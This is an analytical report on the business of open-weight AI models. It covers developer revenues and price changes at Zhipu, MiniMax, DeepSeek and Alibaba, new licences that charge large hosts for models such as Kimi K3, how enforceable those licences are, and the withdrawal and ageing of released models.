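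Sales have risen a lot since June. Zhipu's managers put the annualised revenue of its API platform at $1.6 billion at the end of August, according to Huxiu (虎嗅), in *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). They multiplied August's revenue by twelve, so the platform earned about $133 million that month, nearly as much as the whole company earned in the first half of the year. MiniMax announced more than $800 million, but it multiplied a single week's revenue by 52. Huxiu's *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026) points out that a promotion or product launch that week would inflate the result.

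Zhipu's August sales may have come close to paying for its research. At the first half's API margin of 24.6%, they would have produced about 220 million yuan of gross profit, while the company spent an average of 355 million yuan a month on research. A margin of about 40% would have covered that spending, but research spending is rising too, and Zhipu also has to pay for sales and administration.

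Zhipu's margin by then is unclear. The company says that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, while its cost per token fell by 80%. In 2025 its API business spent about 81% of its revenue on serving customers. If both changes had applied to all its traffic, that share would have fallen to about 8%, but in the first half of 2026 it was still 75%. Most of the improvement may have come in the summer, or the lower cost may apply only to some models. Zhipu may also have been paying for machines it couldn't keep busy. Its next accounts should show which explanation is closest.

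Neither company reports separately what it earned from models with public weights. Zhipu doesn't break down its API revenue by GLM model. More than a third of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer products such as Hailuo AI, its video service. MiniMax published its open video model, H3, after the half-year had ended, so the accounts include no revenue from it. Within three weeks people had downloaded H3 more than 24 million times and made over 300 derivatives, but Huxiu thought it was too early to say whether MiniMax would make money from it.

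Even a breakdown of revenue by model would not show how much a developer earned by releasing the weights. If Zhipu had kept GLM's weights private, some of its current customers might never have heard of the model, but others might be paying more, and some who now pay rival hosts might be paying Zhipu. Zhipu argues that open releases give its models the wide distribution they need to get feedback from real tasks, though most of that feedback goes to whoever runs the model.

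### DeepSeek raises its prices

On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of output tokens on its API to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. It also introduced different prices for peak and off-peak hours, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Mozilla calls the increase the first in the list price of an open model. Prices had been falling for years, and Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly one sixtieth as much as 45 months earlier.

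Whether DeepSeek was first is debatable, since Zhipu's average price had also doubled by the end of August. But some of Zhipu's increase may have come from customers moving to newer, more expensive models, whereas DeepSeek charged more for models it was already selling. The new prices were still low. When Moonshot launched K3, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Even the largest increase would bring that to about $4, slightly less than Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2.

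DeepSeek raised its prices even though other hosts could sell the same models, which suggests that competition does not always force a developer's price down to its running costs. But its old price may have been too low for other hosts to match, in which case the increase only brought DeepSeek closer to what they were already charging.

Customers do not seem to have left. V4 Flash recorded 7.22 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week in early August. In the week from 19 October, a newer model, V4.1 Flash, recorded 33.6 trillion, according to Global Times. The two counts may not cover the same services, and the newer model may have had a different price. Without DeepSeek's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the increase made the company profitable.

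### Private installations

Some banks, public bodies and other organisations want to run a model on their own machines because of data security or regulation. Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue from such installations in the first half of 2025. A year later they brought in 129 million yuan, a fifth less, and made up 13.5% of revenue. Their gross margin fell from 59.1% to 37.9%, but was still higher than the API's.

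Zhipu says the decline happened because it had become more selective about projects and some customers had moved to its API. Free weights may also have contributed. A company with good engineers can install a published GLM model without paying Zhipu, so Zhipu has to charge for fitting the model into the customer's systems.

Zhipu's accounts are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Revenue from general-purpose models for companies, which Zhipu mostly installs privately, fell by 55%. Revenue from agents built for particular companies quadrupled to 56 million yuan. The agents had a lower margin, 35.6% against 42.3%, because Zhipu had to do more development for each customer. Selling services around a free model can make money, but each new customer brings more work, so the business doesn't grow as easily as an API.

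### Cloud sales at Alibaba

Alibaba earns money from Qwen differently, because its customers also rent its computers. Its revenue from AI-related products rose from 12.38 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), to 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third, according to Global Times. The third-quarter figure was about 29% of the cloud and computing division's revenue of 60.97 billion yuan, as Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026).

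Only part of Alibaba's AI-related revenue comes from selling access to models. On the company's August call with investors, managers said this business was running at more than 16 billion yuan a year, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is about 4 billion a quarter, or a little over a fifth of AI-related revenue if all of it counts as such. Most of it came from Alibaba's own models, and a sizeable amount came from other developers' models. Alibaba's own models include closed ones such as Qwen3.7-Max, so the income from running open Qwen models must have been smaller still.

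The open models may also bring in customers who then rent computing power, storage or other services, which could be worth much more than the model sales. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64% in the third quarter. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that AI-related products were the main reason for the growth in recurring sales. But Alibaba doesn't report how many of those customers came because of Qwen or how many use an open version of it.

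Managers also told investors that Alibaba earned similar margins on its own models and on other companies' models. So a good open model from another developer can be nearly as useful to a cloud company as its own, and the company doesn't have to pay to train it. Alibaba's cloud division made an operating profit, before certain costs, of 5.6 billion yuan in the second quarter. The division that contains its AI laboratories lost 13.9 billion yuan, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

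That loss also covers the Qwen consumer app, the QwenWork office agent and the training of closed models, so open models account for only part of it. Managers might still ask, because of the loss, how much Qwen adds to cloud sales. Alibaba could answer that it needs its own models in case other developers close theirs or start charging hosts, and that a cloud provider without a strong model of its own would have less to offer.

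### Money from investors

Investors have supplied far more money than customers have. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.2 each when it listed in January 2026, and on 22 June the price briefly reached HK$2,980. In July it sold new shares at HK$1,588 each and raised about HK$31.4 billion, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). That is about $4 billion, or 28 times its revenue for the first half of the year, and would pay for more than six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half.

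The timing of the share placing was lucky for Zhipu. It was completed on 13 July, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), issued under the company's previous English name. Moonshot launched K3 three days later, and Zhipu's shares fell by more than a third in two days. On 31 August they closed at HK$1,195, a quarter below what the July investors had paid but still about ten times the listing price.

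MiniMax's market value peaked at HK$430 billion in March and had fallen to about HK$110 billion by late August. The company had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the first half's rate, excluding the accounting items.

Open releases probably helped both companies become known outside China, but investors have put even more money into closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors may care more about how good a company's models are and how fast its sales are growing than about whether anyone can download the models. Their money also isn't ordinary income from open weights, because they expect to get it back from future profits, which adds to the pressure to charge.

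### Heavy use, modest income

On OpenRouter, people use open models more than closed ones. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of tokens in the most recent week of data, counting only traffic that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August had open weights, and Chinese developers made seven of those eight.

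OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers are unusually willing to switch. Tunguz, a venture investor, says open models still account for a fraction of the computing used to run AI. The shares can also move quickly. Before Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, it put the model on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode under a false name. According to Zhipu, people used more than 62 trillion tokens of it in six days, which raised total traffic by over 20%.

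Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often, and people who try a model and then drop it pay very little to anyone.

Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending, because they are usually cheaper. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% as much. Many open models are much cheaper than that. If open models had 69.1% of the tokens and cost 30% as much as closed ones, they would account for 40% of spending. If they cost 5% as much, they would account for 10%. Hosts keep part of this spending, and sometimes all of it.

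*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, estimates that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones wherever the open model was both cheaper and better. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of tokens on average, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. To reach their estimate, Nagle and Yue extended this pattern to the whole market. Benchmark scores also may not capture why customers prefer a particular model. They may trust the seller more, for example, or want support when the service breaks.

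Since then, open models have overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter, so some customers have presumably made part of that saving. But when a customer replaces a $10 bill from a closed developer with a $2 bill from an independent host, the customer saves $8, the closed developer loses a sale, and the developer of the open model may get nothing. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories earn almost nothing when others host their models, which is why Goldman Sachs thinks they may start charging cloud platforms.

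A developer can earn little from open-weight models even when they are very popular. Global Times reported that Zhipu's GLM models accounted for more than 60% of open-weight model use on 2 November, based on figures from Databricks, an American data company. Zhipu's accounts don't show whether it earned anything from that use.

### How Harvey gained from Kimi K3

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, shows how much a customer can gain from cheaper open weights. At the start of 2026 its gross margin was about 50%, so it spent about 50 cents on serving its users for every dollar they paid. In March it updated its AI agents, and users began to use them much more. By June its margin was minus 50%, so it was spending $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. Most of this went on models rented from other companies, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin,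 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report.

In August Harvey released its own model, made by training Kimi K3 further for legal work. Harvey's gross margin then became positive again, which means it had cut its costs by more than 50 cents per dollar of revenue within a few months, while its token use had grown twentyfold over the year.

K3 may not account for all of Harvey's savings. Bloomberg's figures came from unnamed people, who said Harvey had also made other changes to how it used AI, and Harvey declined to comment on the figures. It could have saved money by sending simple questions to smaller models, for example, or by limiting how long its agents worked on each task. Without figures for each change, the case shows only that a company spending heavily on closed models found a cheaper way to work that included K3.

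Other companies are trying something similar. Abridge is building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights, and Decagon, which makes customer-service software, sends 80% of its customers' questions to its own models. The financial software company Ramp is considering training a model for the first time. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the idea had made "absolutely no sense a year ago".

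Whatever Harvey pays Moonshot, if anything, the company, which investors value at $15.6 billion, has gotten much of the benefit of K3 without paying to train it. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. If Harvey uses K3 for routine work and rents a closed model for the rest, Anthropic may keep the work for which it can charge the most.

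## How do the newer licences charge for open weights?

A developer can let most people use a model for free but require companies that sell access to it to make a deal with the developer first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Alibaba and Meta published models on similar terms within three months. Software companies such as MongoDB and HashiCorp had earlier written licences that kept cloud providers from reselling their programs. An AI developer with too few chips to serve everyone may instead prefer that other companies keep selling access to its model and pay for the right to do so.

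### Seven licences compared

Moonshot AI publishes the K3 licence alongside the weights. The programmer Willison quotes the conditions for Kimi K2 and Devstral 2, Mistral's coding model, in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. Brand and Lambert (2026) quote the condition for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. The entries for Alibaba and Meta's newest model rely on press descriptions, mainly eWeek's August 2026 report on the Qwen3.8 licences and Riley's (2026) *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

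| Model | Who has to do something | Threshold | What they owe | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Any company, counting its affiliates | 700 million monthly users when the model came out | A licence from Meta, which can refuse | All other use within Meta's rules, including hosting |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Companies with a large product that uses the model | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Kimi K2" displayed in the product | Everything, including hosting |
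| Devstral 2, December 2025 | Any company | $20 million in revenue the month before | They get no rights under the licence | Use by smaller companies |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosts and their affiliates | $20 million in group revenue over 12 months | An agreement with Moonshot | Internal use, and hosting by smaller groups |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Hosts and sellers of "AI work assistants" | $50 million over 12 months | A licence from Alibaba Cloud | Internal use and some narrow tools |
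| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosts and their affiliates | $10 billion in group revenue over 12 months | A security review by Zhipu | Everything for everyone else |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Hosts | $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months | An agreement with Meta | Adapting the model or building it into other software |

Meta's 2023 condition affected only a handful of very large companies, those with more than 700 million users in the month before the model came out. A start-up that passed that number later kept its rights. Moonshot used its K2 licence to ask for publicity instead of money.

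Devstral 2 had much harsher terms. Its licence gives no rights to a company above the revenue threshold, even for internal use, and the ban covers derivatives that other people make. It counts the revenue of a user's employer, so strictly speaking, an engineer at a large bank couldn't try the model at home.

The terms of the four licences from 2026 depend on what a company does as well as how much it earns. A manufacturer with billions in sales, for example, can run any of the four models for its own staff without asking permission.

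Developers have mostly kept these conditions for their largest models. Mistral released Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0, Alibaba did the same with Qwen3.8-27B, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. Small models are harder to charge for because many people can run them without a host. *GLM-5.3*, by the technology company noze, reports 441,348 downloads of the Flash model by 2 September and 94,403 of the larger one. The licence may explain some of the difference, but Flash also has less than half as many weights, so more people can run it.

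Size doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek's main models are under MIT, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, is under Apache 2.0.

### How the Kimi K3 condition works

Moonshot's K2 licence sets a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue for one product that uses the model. The main condition of the K3 licence keeps the $20 million figure but applies it to the revenue of a whole corporate group over twelve months. The K2 threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year, so the K3 threshold is a twelfth as high, and revenue from the group's other products also counts towards it.

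The condition applies only if the company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business. The licence defines this as letting outsiders use or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A customer who sends prompts through an API has that control. The definition excludes finished products that use the model only inside particular features, and services that only relay requests to models on other companies' machines, as OpenRouter does.

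If the company meets that test, it has to add up its revenue and that of all its affiliates over any twelve months in a row, whether or not the money came from K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

A company that meets both tests needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from K3, "for any commercial purpose". This covers more than hosting, so a cloud company without an agreement couldn't use K3 in its own customer-service chatbot either.

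The licence doesn't set a price. Moonshot can ask one host for a share of revenue and another for a fixed fee, or refuse to deal with a host.

K3 also keeps a version of the K2 rule, so large products have to display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule applies to internal use, or to anyone who gets the model from Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". A popular app could therefore leave out the name by renting K3 from a certified partner instead of running its own copy, which gives hosts another reason to make a deal with Moonshot.

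Renting can also bring new restrictions. Databricks offers Kimi models to its customers but forbids them to use the models or their output to build competing models. The public K3 licence, which applies to companies that download K3, contains no such ban.

### Three invented companies

A host that earns $18 million a year from all its services can sell access to K3 without contacting Moonshot. If its revenue grows to $20.4 million a year, it will need an agreement, even if only $100,000 of that comes from K3. It would also need one if a telephone company with $900 million in sales bought it, because the buyer's revenue would then count.

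The exemption for small hosts is useful but narrow, because K3 is so large. Moonshot recommends running it on clusters of at least 64 processors. At $3 an hour per processor, a cluster would cost about $1.7 million a year to rent, or 9% of this host's revenue. The host could afford one cluster, but it couldn't add many more without growing past the threshold.

A cloud provider with $40 billion in revenue that expects to sell $3 million of K3 in a year would need an agreement with Moonshot. If Moonshot asked for 20% of those sales, the provider would pay $600,000. It could instead decline and offer its customers an MIT-licensed model, and it might well do so if few of them had asked for K3 by name.

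A bank with $10 billion in revenue could run K3 on its own servers to summarise loan files for its staff. It would owe nothing, because it doesn't sell access to models and no outsider sees the output. If it sent customers letters written by K3, the use would no longer count as internal under the licence, because third parties would see the output. The bank still wouldn't be a host, so it wouldn't need an agreement, but it might have to display the name "Kimi K3" if the letters were part of a service with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

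If the bank's parent company also owned a small cloud business that sells access to language models, the bank would be the affiliate of a host and would need an agreement before sending the letters. The summaries for its staff would still be free.

The same definition may explain how Harvey could benefit so much from K3 without owing Moonshot anything. Lawyers use Harvey's software as a finished product, which doesn't count as hosting under the K3 licence. But if Harvey rents machines from a host that runs the adapted model, the host may need an agreement.

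### Prices in the first days

Moonshot released the K3 weights on 27 July. By that evening, OpenRouter was offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Hosts often charge very different prices for the same MIT-licensed model. After DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while the hosts Together AI and Fireworks charged about $7 and $8. DeepSeek's price was unusually low, so competition from other hosts had little effect on it at first.

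It is tempting to conclude that Moonshot's agreements kept the price of K3 up, but a revenue share alone wouldn't do that. If a host pays a share s of its revenue and each unit costs c to serve, it breaks even at a price of

c / (1 − s).

A 20% revenue share raises a host's break-even price by a quarter, for example from $1 to $1.25. K3's price was many times higher than the running costs that SemiAnalysis measured, so hosts could have paid Moonshot a fifth of their revenue and still charged far less than Moonshot did.

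Other explanations fit at least as well. Machines that could run K3 were scarce in the first days, so hosts had no reason to offer discounts. Hosts may also copy the developer's price at launch because they don't yet know their own costs. The agreements could contain a minimum price, but their terms are private.

Later releases also suggest that prices are a poor guide to licence fees. The host Featherless lists GLM-5.3 at $4.40 per million output tokens (*GLM 5.3*, 2026), the same price Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2, although the GLM-5.3 licence doesn't require hosts to pay. The licence for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max requires large hosts to get Alibaba's permission, yet the cloud company Vercel offers access to that version from $1.65 per million input tokens, while Alibaba charges $2 for its own version. Part of the discount may be because the open version lacks features such as image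 input.

Moonshot itself charges less for K3.1 Pro than for K3. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the newer model launched in October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Competition from closed models can therefore limit the income from hosts too. If a host gave Moonshot 20% of its sales at Moonshot's prices, Moonshot would receive $3 per million output tokens from K3 but only $2 from K3.1 Pro.

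### Goldman Sachs's "paid weights" forecast

On 28 July 2026, one day after the K3 weights came out, Dina reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese developers might start charging cloud platforms to host their models. Goldman called this "paid weights" and named Moonshot and Zhipu as candidates. It saw the fees as a way to earn money from wide use without closing the models.

Dina still described K3 as free for anyone to host, but Moonshot had already changed that. Charging hosts also predates K3. A court filing made public in March 2025 showed that Meta received a share of revenue from some companies that hosted Llama, although its chief executive had said that selling access wasn't its business model.

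Alibaba was the next company to try. On 7 August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open model, but had not settled on a percentage. Until then, Alibaba had charged for use of its models on Alibaba Cloud, but most of its open models were free for companies to run in their own data centres.

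Five days later, Alibaba released the weights under a licence that requires large hosts to get a separate licence, as Vercel's summary of the terms also explains. None of the public descriptions gives a percentage, so Alibaba may be negotiating a revenue share with each host privately, or may have settled for fixed fees.

Alibaba's terms cover more kinds of business than Moonshot's, because they include "AI work assistants". Alibaba sells its own assistant, QwenWork, so the condition also gives it some control over competing products. A company like Harvey, which probably owes nothing under the K3 licence, might need permission under Alibaba's. The exemption for certain single-purpose tools could cover it, depending on how Alibaba interprets "single purpose".

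eWeek sees the free 27-billion-weight model as a way to find future customers. Small companies build products on it, grow, need the larger model, and then "inevitably face the $50 million trigger". That is too strong, since a growing company that uses the model only internally never reaches the trigger, and others could switch to a different developer's model.

Zhipu, the other company Goldman named, did not charge hosts. It had published its earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, and the GLM-5.3 licence of 25 August repeats nearly all of the MIT text. It adds a condition that the largest hosts must pass a security review, whose scope and method Zhipu "reasonably" determines.

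Zhipu had a plausible safety reason for requiring reviews. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company delayed releasing the weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting security holes. But reviewing a few giant hosts does little to stop misuse when anyone can download the model, and smaller hosts with weaker security don't need to pass a review. The condition also gives Zhipu a say over whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell its model, which could be commercially useful later. The condition's effect depends on how Zhipu runs the reviews.

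MiniMax's licence for its M3 model requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and forbids certain uses, according to Brand and Lambert. In September they saw a split between countries, with Google and Meta moving to Apache 2.0 and the leading Chinese developers becoming more restrictive. Five weeks later Meta released Muse Spark Open with the same $20 million threshold as K3. Meta also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. A model's size and training cost now seem to explain restrictive licences better than the developer's nationality does.

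Goldman correctly predicted that developers would start charging hosts, though it expected the change mainly in China. None of these developers has published what hosts pay, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether paid weights earn enough to make a difference. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence and raised its own API prices instead. Alibaba had a paid-weights licence available in November but still kept Qwen4-Max closed, which suggests that it expected to earn more as the only seller.

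### Could a developer enforce these terms?

Like most open-source software licences, the K3 licence grants permission to copy and use the model, subject to conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court decided that someone who ignores the conditions of such a licence may be infringing copyright, in which case a court can order them to stop.

That argument depends on the unsettled question of whether copyright protects weights. The K3 package also includes code and documentation, which copyright usually does protect, but a host can avoid using them by running separate software such as vLLM. Trade-secret law doesn't help much because published weights are no longer secret.

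The alternative is contract law, which requires the host to have agreed to the terms. Alibaba's older licence for some Qwen models, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen License Agreement 2024*, treats anyone who uses or distributes the model as having accepted its terms. The K3 licence has no such sentence, though a court might still find that a host accepted the terms by downloading the model from a page that displayed them. Someone who got a copy from a third person and never saw the licence would be harder to bind, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it, while copyright applies to everyone.

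American courts have also refused to let companies use contracts as a substitute for copyright. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics but doesn't own the rights to them, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. In 2022 an appeals court rejected the claim because federal copyright law overrode it. A host could make a similar argument about weights, but a court might rule differently because selling access to a model isn't the same as copying lyrics.

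The licences also have gaps. The K3 licence gives Moonshot no right to inspect a host's accounts, contains no rules on termination, and doesn't specify which country's law applies. It doesn't define "affiliates" either, so it is unclear whether a host has to count the revenue of an investor that owns 30% of it. Brand and Lambert criticise the GLM-5.3 licence for also leaving the term undefined. Its Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, so the two versions might not cover the same companies. They think this uncertainty discourages companies from adopting the model.

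A signed agreement would solve most of these problems, since it can set a price, grant a right to check the accounts and name the court that would hear disputes. Interconnected reports that American companies have been signing such agreements with Moonshot, and that the agreements also give regulators something to act on. The public licence may therefore matter most as a way to start negotiations, because a large cloud company would usually rather pay a modest fee than risk being the first to test the law.

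Developers can easily find the hosts that sell their models openly, because hosts advertise the names that customers search for, such as "Kimi K3". Derivatives are harder to find. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and a user noticed a Kimi identifier in the name of the model the software was calling. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised partner, the host Fireworks. Outsiders might not have noticed if the name had been less revealing. They can compare the weights of two public models, but when a company keeps its adapted version private, they can see only the output.

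NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed copy of Alibaba's model. Its page names NVIDIA's own licence as the governing terms, describes the model as ready for commercial use, and lists the original Qwen model only under additional information. A host that meant to follow the rules but read no further could miss Alibaba's $50 million condition.

Competition may limit these terms as much as the law does. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because good models with simpler terms were available, so a fairly small restriction could make someone choose another model. Moonshot can probably ask more of hosts than Meta could then, as long as customers specifically want K3. Its position would weaken if DeepSeek released an equally good model under the MIT licence.

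## Can a released model be withdrawn, and how does it age?

A developer can take a model off a website in a few minutes, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. The most common licences also don't let it stop people from using those copies. Released models become less useful over time because better ones come out and often nobody maintains the old ones.

### What a licence lets a developer take back

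Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. The main exception is that a user who sues over patents in the licensed work loses the patent rights that came with it. The MIT licence doesn't specify how long its permission lasts. Lawyers occasionally argue about whether an owner could withdraw a permission that it gave for free and never called irrevocable. A company that had built a product on an MIT-licensed model could argue that it had relied on the permission, which would probably be a good defence.

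Licences that AI companies write themselves give the developer more power. Meta can end a Llama licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user then has to delete the model. A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property, also loses the licence. But Meta can't withdraw the licence from someone who follows its terms. The licence Stability AI introduced in July 2024 leaves the company more freedom, because it describes the permission it grants as "revocable".

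Some licence clauses give developers powers they cannot use in practice. The licence on the early Stable Diffusion models includes a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Stability had no way to reach copies that people had already downloaded, and many users preferred the older versions.

The Llama 2 licence includes an acceptable-use policy, and Meta keeps the most recent copy on its website. If Meta added a prohibition, it could argue that the new rule applied to copies people already had, though a court might not accept that.

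A stricter licence on a new model does not affect the old one. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is still under the MIT licence, so the largest cloud companies can host it without the security review that GLM-5.3 requires. A developer can edit the licence file beside weights it has published, but people who downloaded the weights before the change keep the terms they received. They may need a dated copy of the licence to prove what those terms were.

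### Deleted models and their copies

Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people who had already downloaded it put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The versions Microsoft had published were under the Apache 2.0 license, so the copies were probably legal.

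That August the company Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that many other image models started from. This broke programs that fetched files from the page automatically. Nair, a developer who posted a workaround on Hugging Face, explained that Diffusers, a popular library for image models, looked up its settings on Runway's page even when the user was loading a different file. Users with a saved copy of Runway's files were unaffected. The others had to point their code to a copy someone else had uploaded, such as the one from flishh, whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that the copy has no connection with Runway. Stability's own pages for Stable Diffusion 2 later disappeared too, and users again found unofficial copies.

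Microsoft has removed other models since WizardLM 2. In September 2025 it disabled the public code for VibeVoice, a speech generator, after people used it in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image model with 4 billion weights, under the MIT licence. Microsoft removed the model from Hugging Face around the end of the month. A user called M-vdBerg re-uploaded it to a page titled *Mage-Flow*, which credits Microsoft and includes checksums for detecting changes to the files.

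M-vdBerg's copy preserves only one of the family's six models. It has a placeholder where Microsoft's original version number should be, so downloaders have to trust M-vdBerg that the files are the ones Microsoft published. No host offered the model when M-vdBerg posted the copy, and M-vdBerg promises on the page to remove it if the rights holder asks.

Copies also survive when a website has good reasons to remove the originals. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which people had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Users organised an archive and moved over 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says that releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking creates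 a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

All these models had users who cared enough to save them. Most of the three million models on Hugging Face probably don't, and one of those could disappear with no surviving copy and no news coverage. Size shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since even Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, fits on one ordinary hard disk, but few people will bother to store a model that large if they can't run it.

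### Dependence on Hugging Face

Many backup copies are on the same website as the originals. One volunteer account on Hugging Face, *backups*, had 15 models, including a version of DeepSeek's R1, and a note asking the company not to delete it. These copies protect users if a developer removes a model, but not if the website fails.

Hugging Face's website sometimes fails. In the forum thread *Page 404 for huggingface.co/facebook/bart-large-mnli*, users reported that all of Meta's models had disappeared. The models soon came back, and in the meantime a user who was offline and had saved copies could still run old code. Another thread, *"Access Denied" trying to download any model* (2026), describes trouble users had downloading public models in July 2026, for reasons unrelated to the models' developers.

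Hugging Face, which more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use, is also due to be sold to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced the agreement on 3 September 2026 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the platform would accept models from every developer, and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to build on it or deploy through it.

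Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December, and the company was still aiming to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

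Nvidia has good reason to keep the site open, because free models help sell its chips, and it would gain little by removing other companies' models. It could gain more by making its own hardware the easiest choice, and Huang's promise not to require Nvidia chips would still allow that. Under the deal, Nvidia would also employ the core team behind llama.cpp, a project it already contributes a lot of code to. Elastic and Redis also made public promises about openness and later broke them.

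If Hugging Face became worse, people could move to a similar site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and anyone may copy permissively licensed models there. The move would be slow and annoying, because they would lose the discussions and the links between models and their derivatives, and thousands of programs download from Hugging Face by default.

### What goes wrong with an old model

A model's weights don't change with age, so a model that scored 80% on a test in 2024 will score about the same in 2030 if someone runs it in the same way. But its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and any faults people discover remain unless someone trains it further. By then, the developer has usually moved on to the next model. Outsiders can add some newer facts by fine-tuning the model or including documents in the prompt, but they can't rebuild it without its training data.

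Newer software can also stop supporting a model. In August 2023 llama.cpp switched to a new file format, and users had to convert their old files or keep an old version of the program. In 2025 vLLM's developers dropped support for BART, a 2019 model design from Meta, when they replaced the program's main engine. The models can still run on old versions of both programs, which remain available but don't receive security fixes.

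Hosts drop old models because idle machines cost money. Suppose a model needs a server with eight chips at $3 an hour each, or about $17,500 a month, and the host charges $3 per million tokens. A customer who uses a billion tokens a month pays $3,000, so the host needs six of these customers to cover the server alone. If one leaves, the host loses money on the model and has a reason to stop offering it. The other five can look for another host, or each rent their own server for almost six times their old bill.

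Many people will probably keep running the models they already have. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites earlier research on Java programmers, who mostly ignored warnings that a function was out of date and never replaced it. The function still worked, as does an old model on one's own machine. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge, compared with 17% who said models didn't perform well enough.

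### How quickly users move on

Meta's Llama is a useful test of how open models age because Meta released no new Llama models after April 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models until March 2026. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell much faster, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model made the list.

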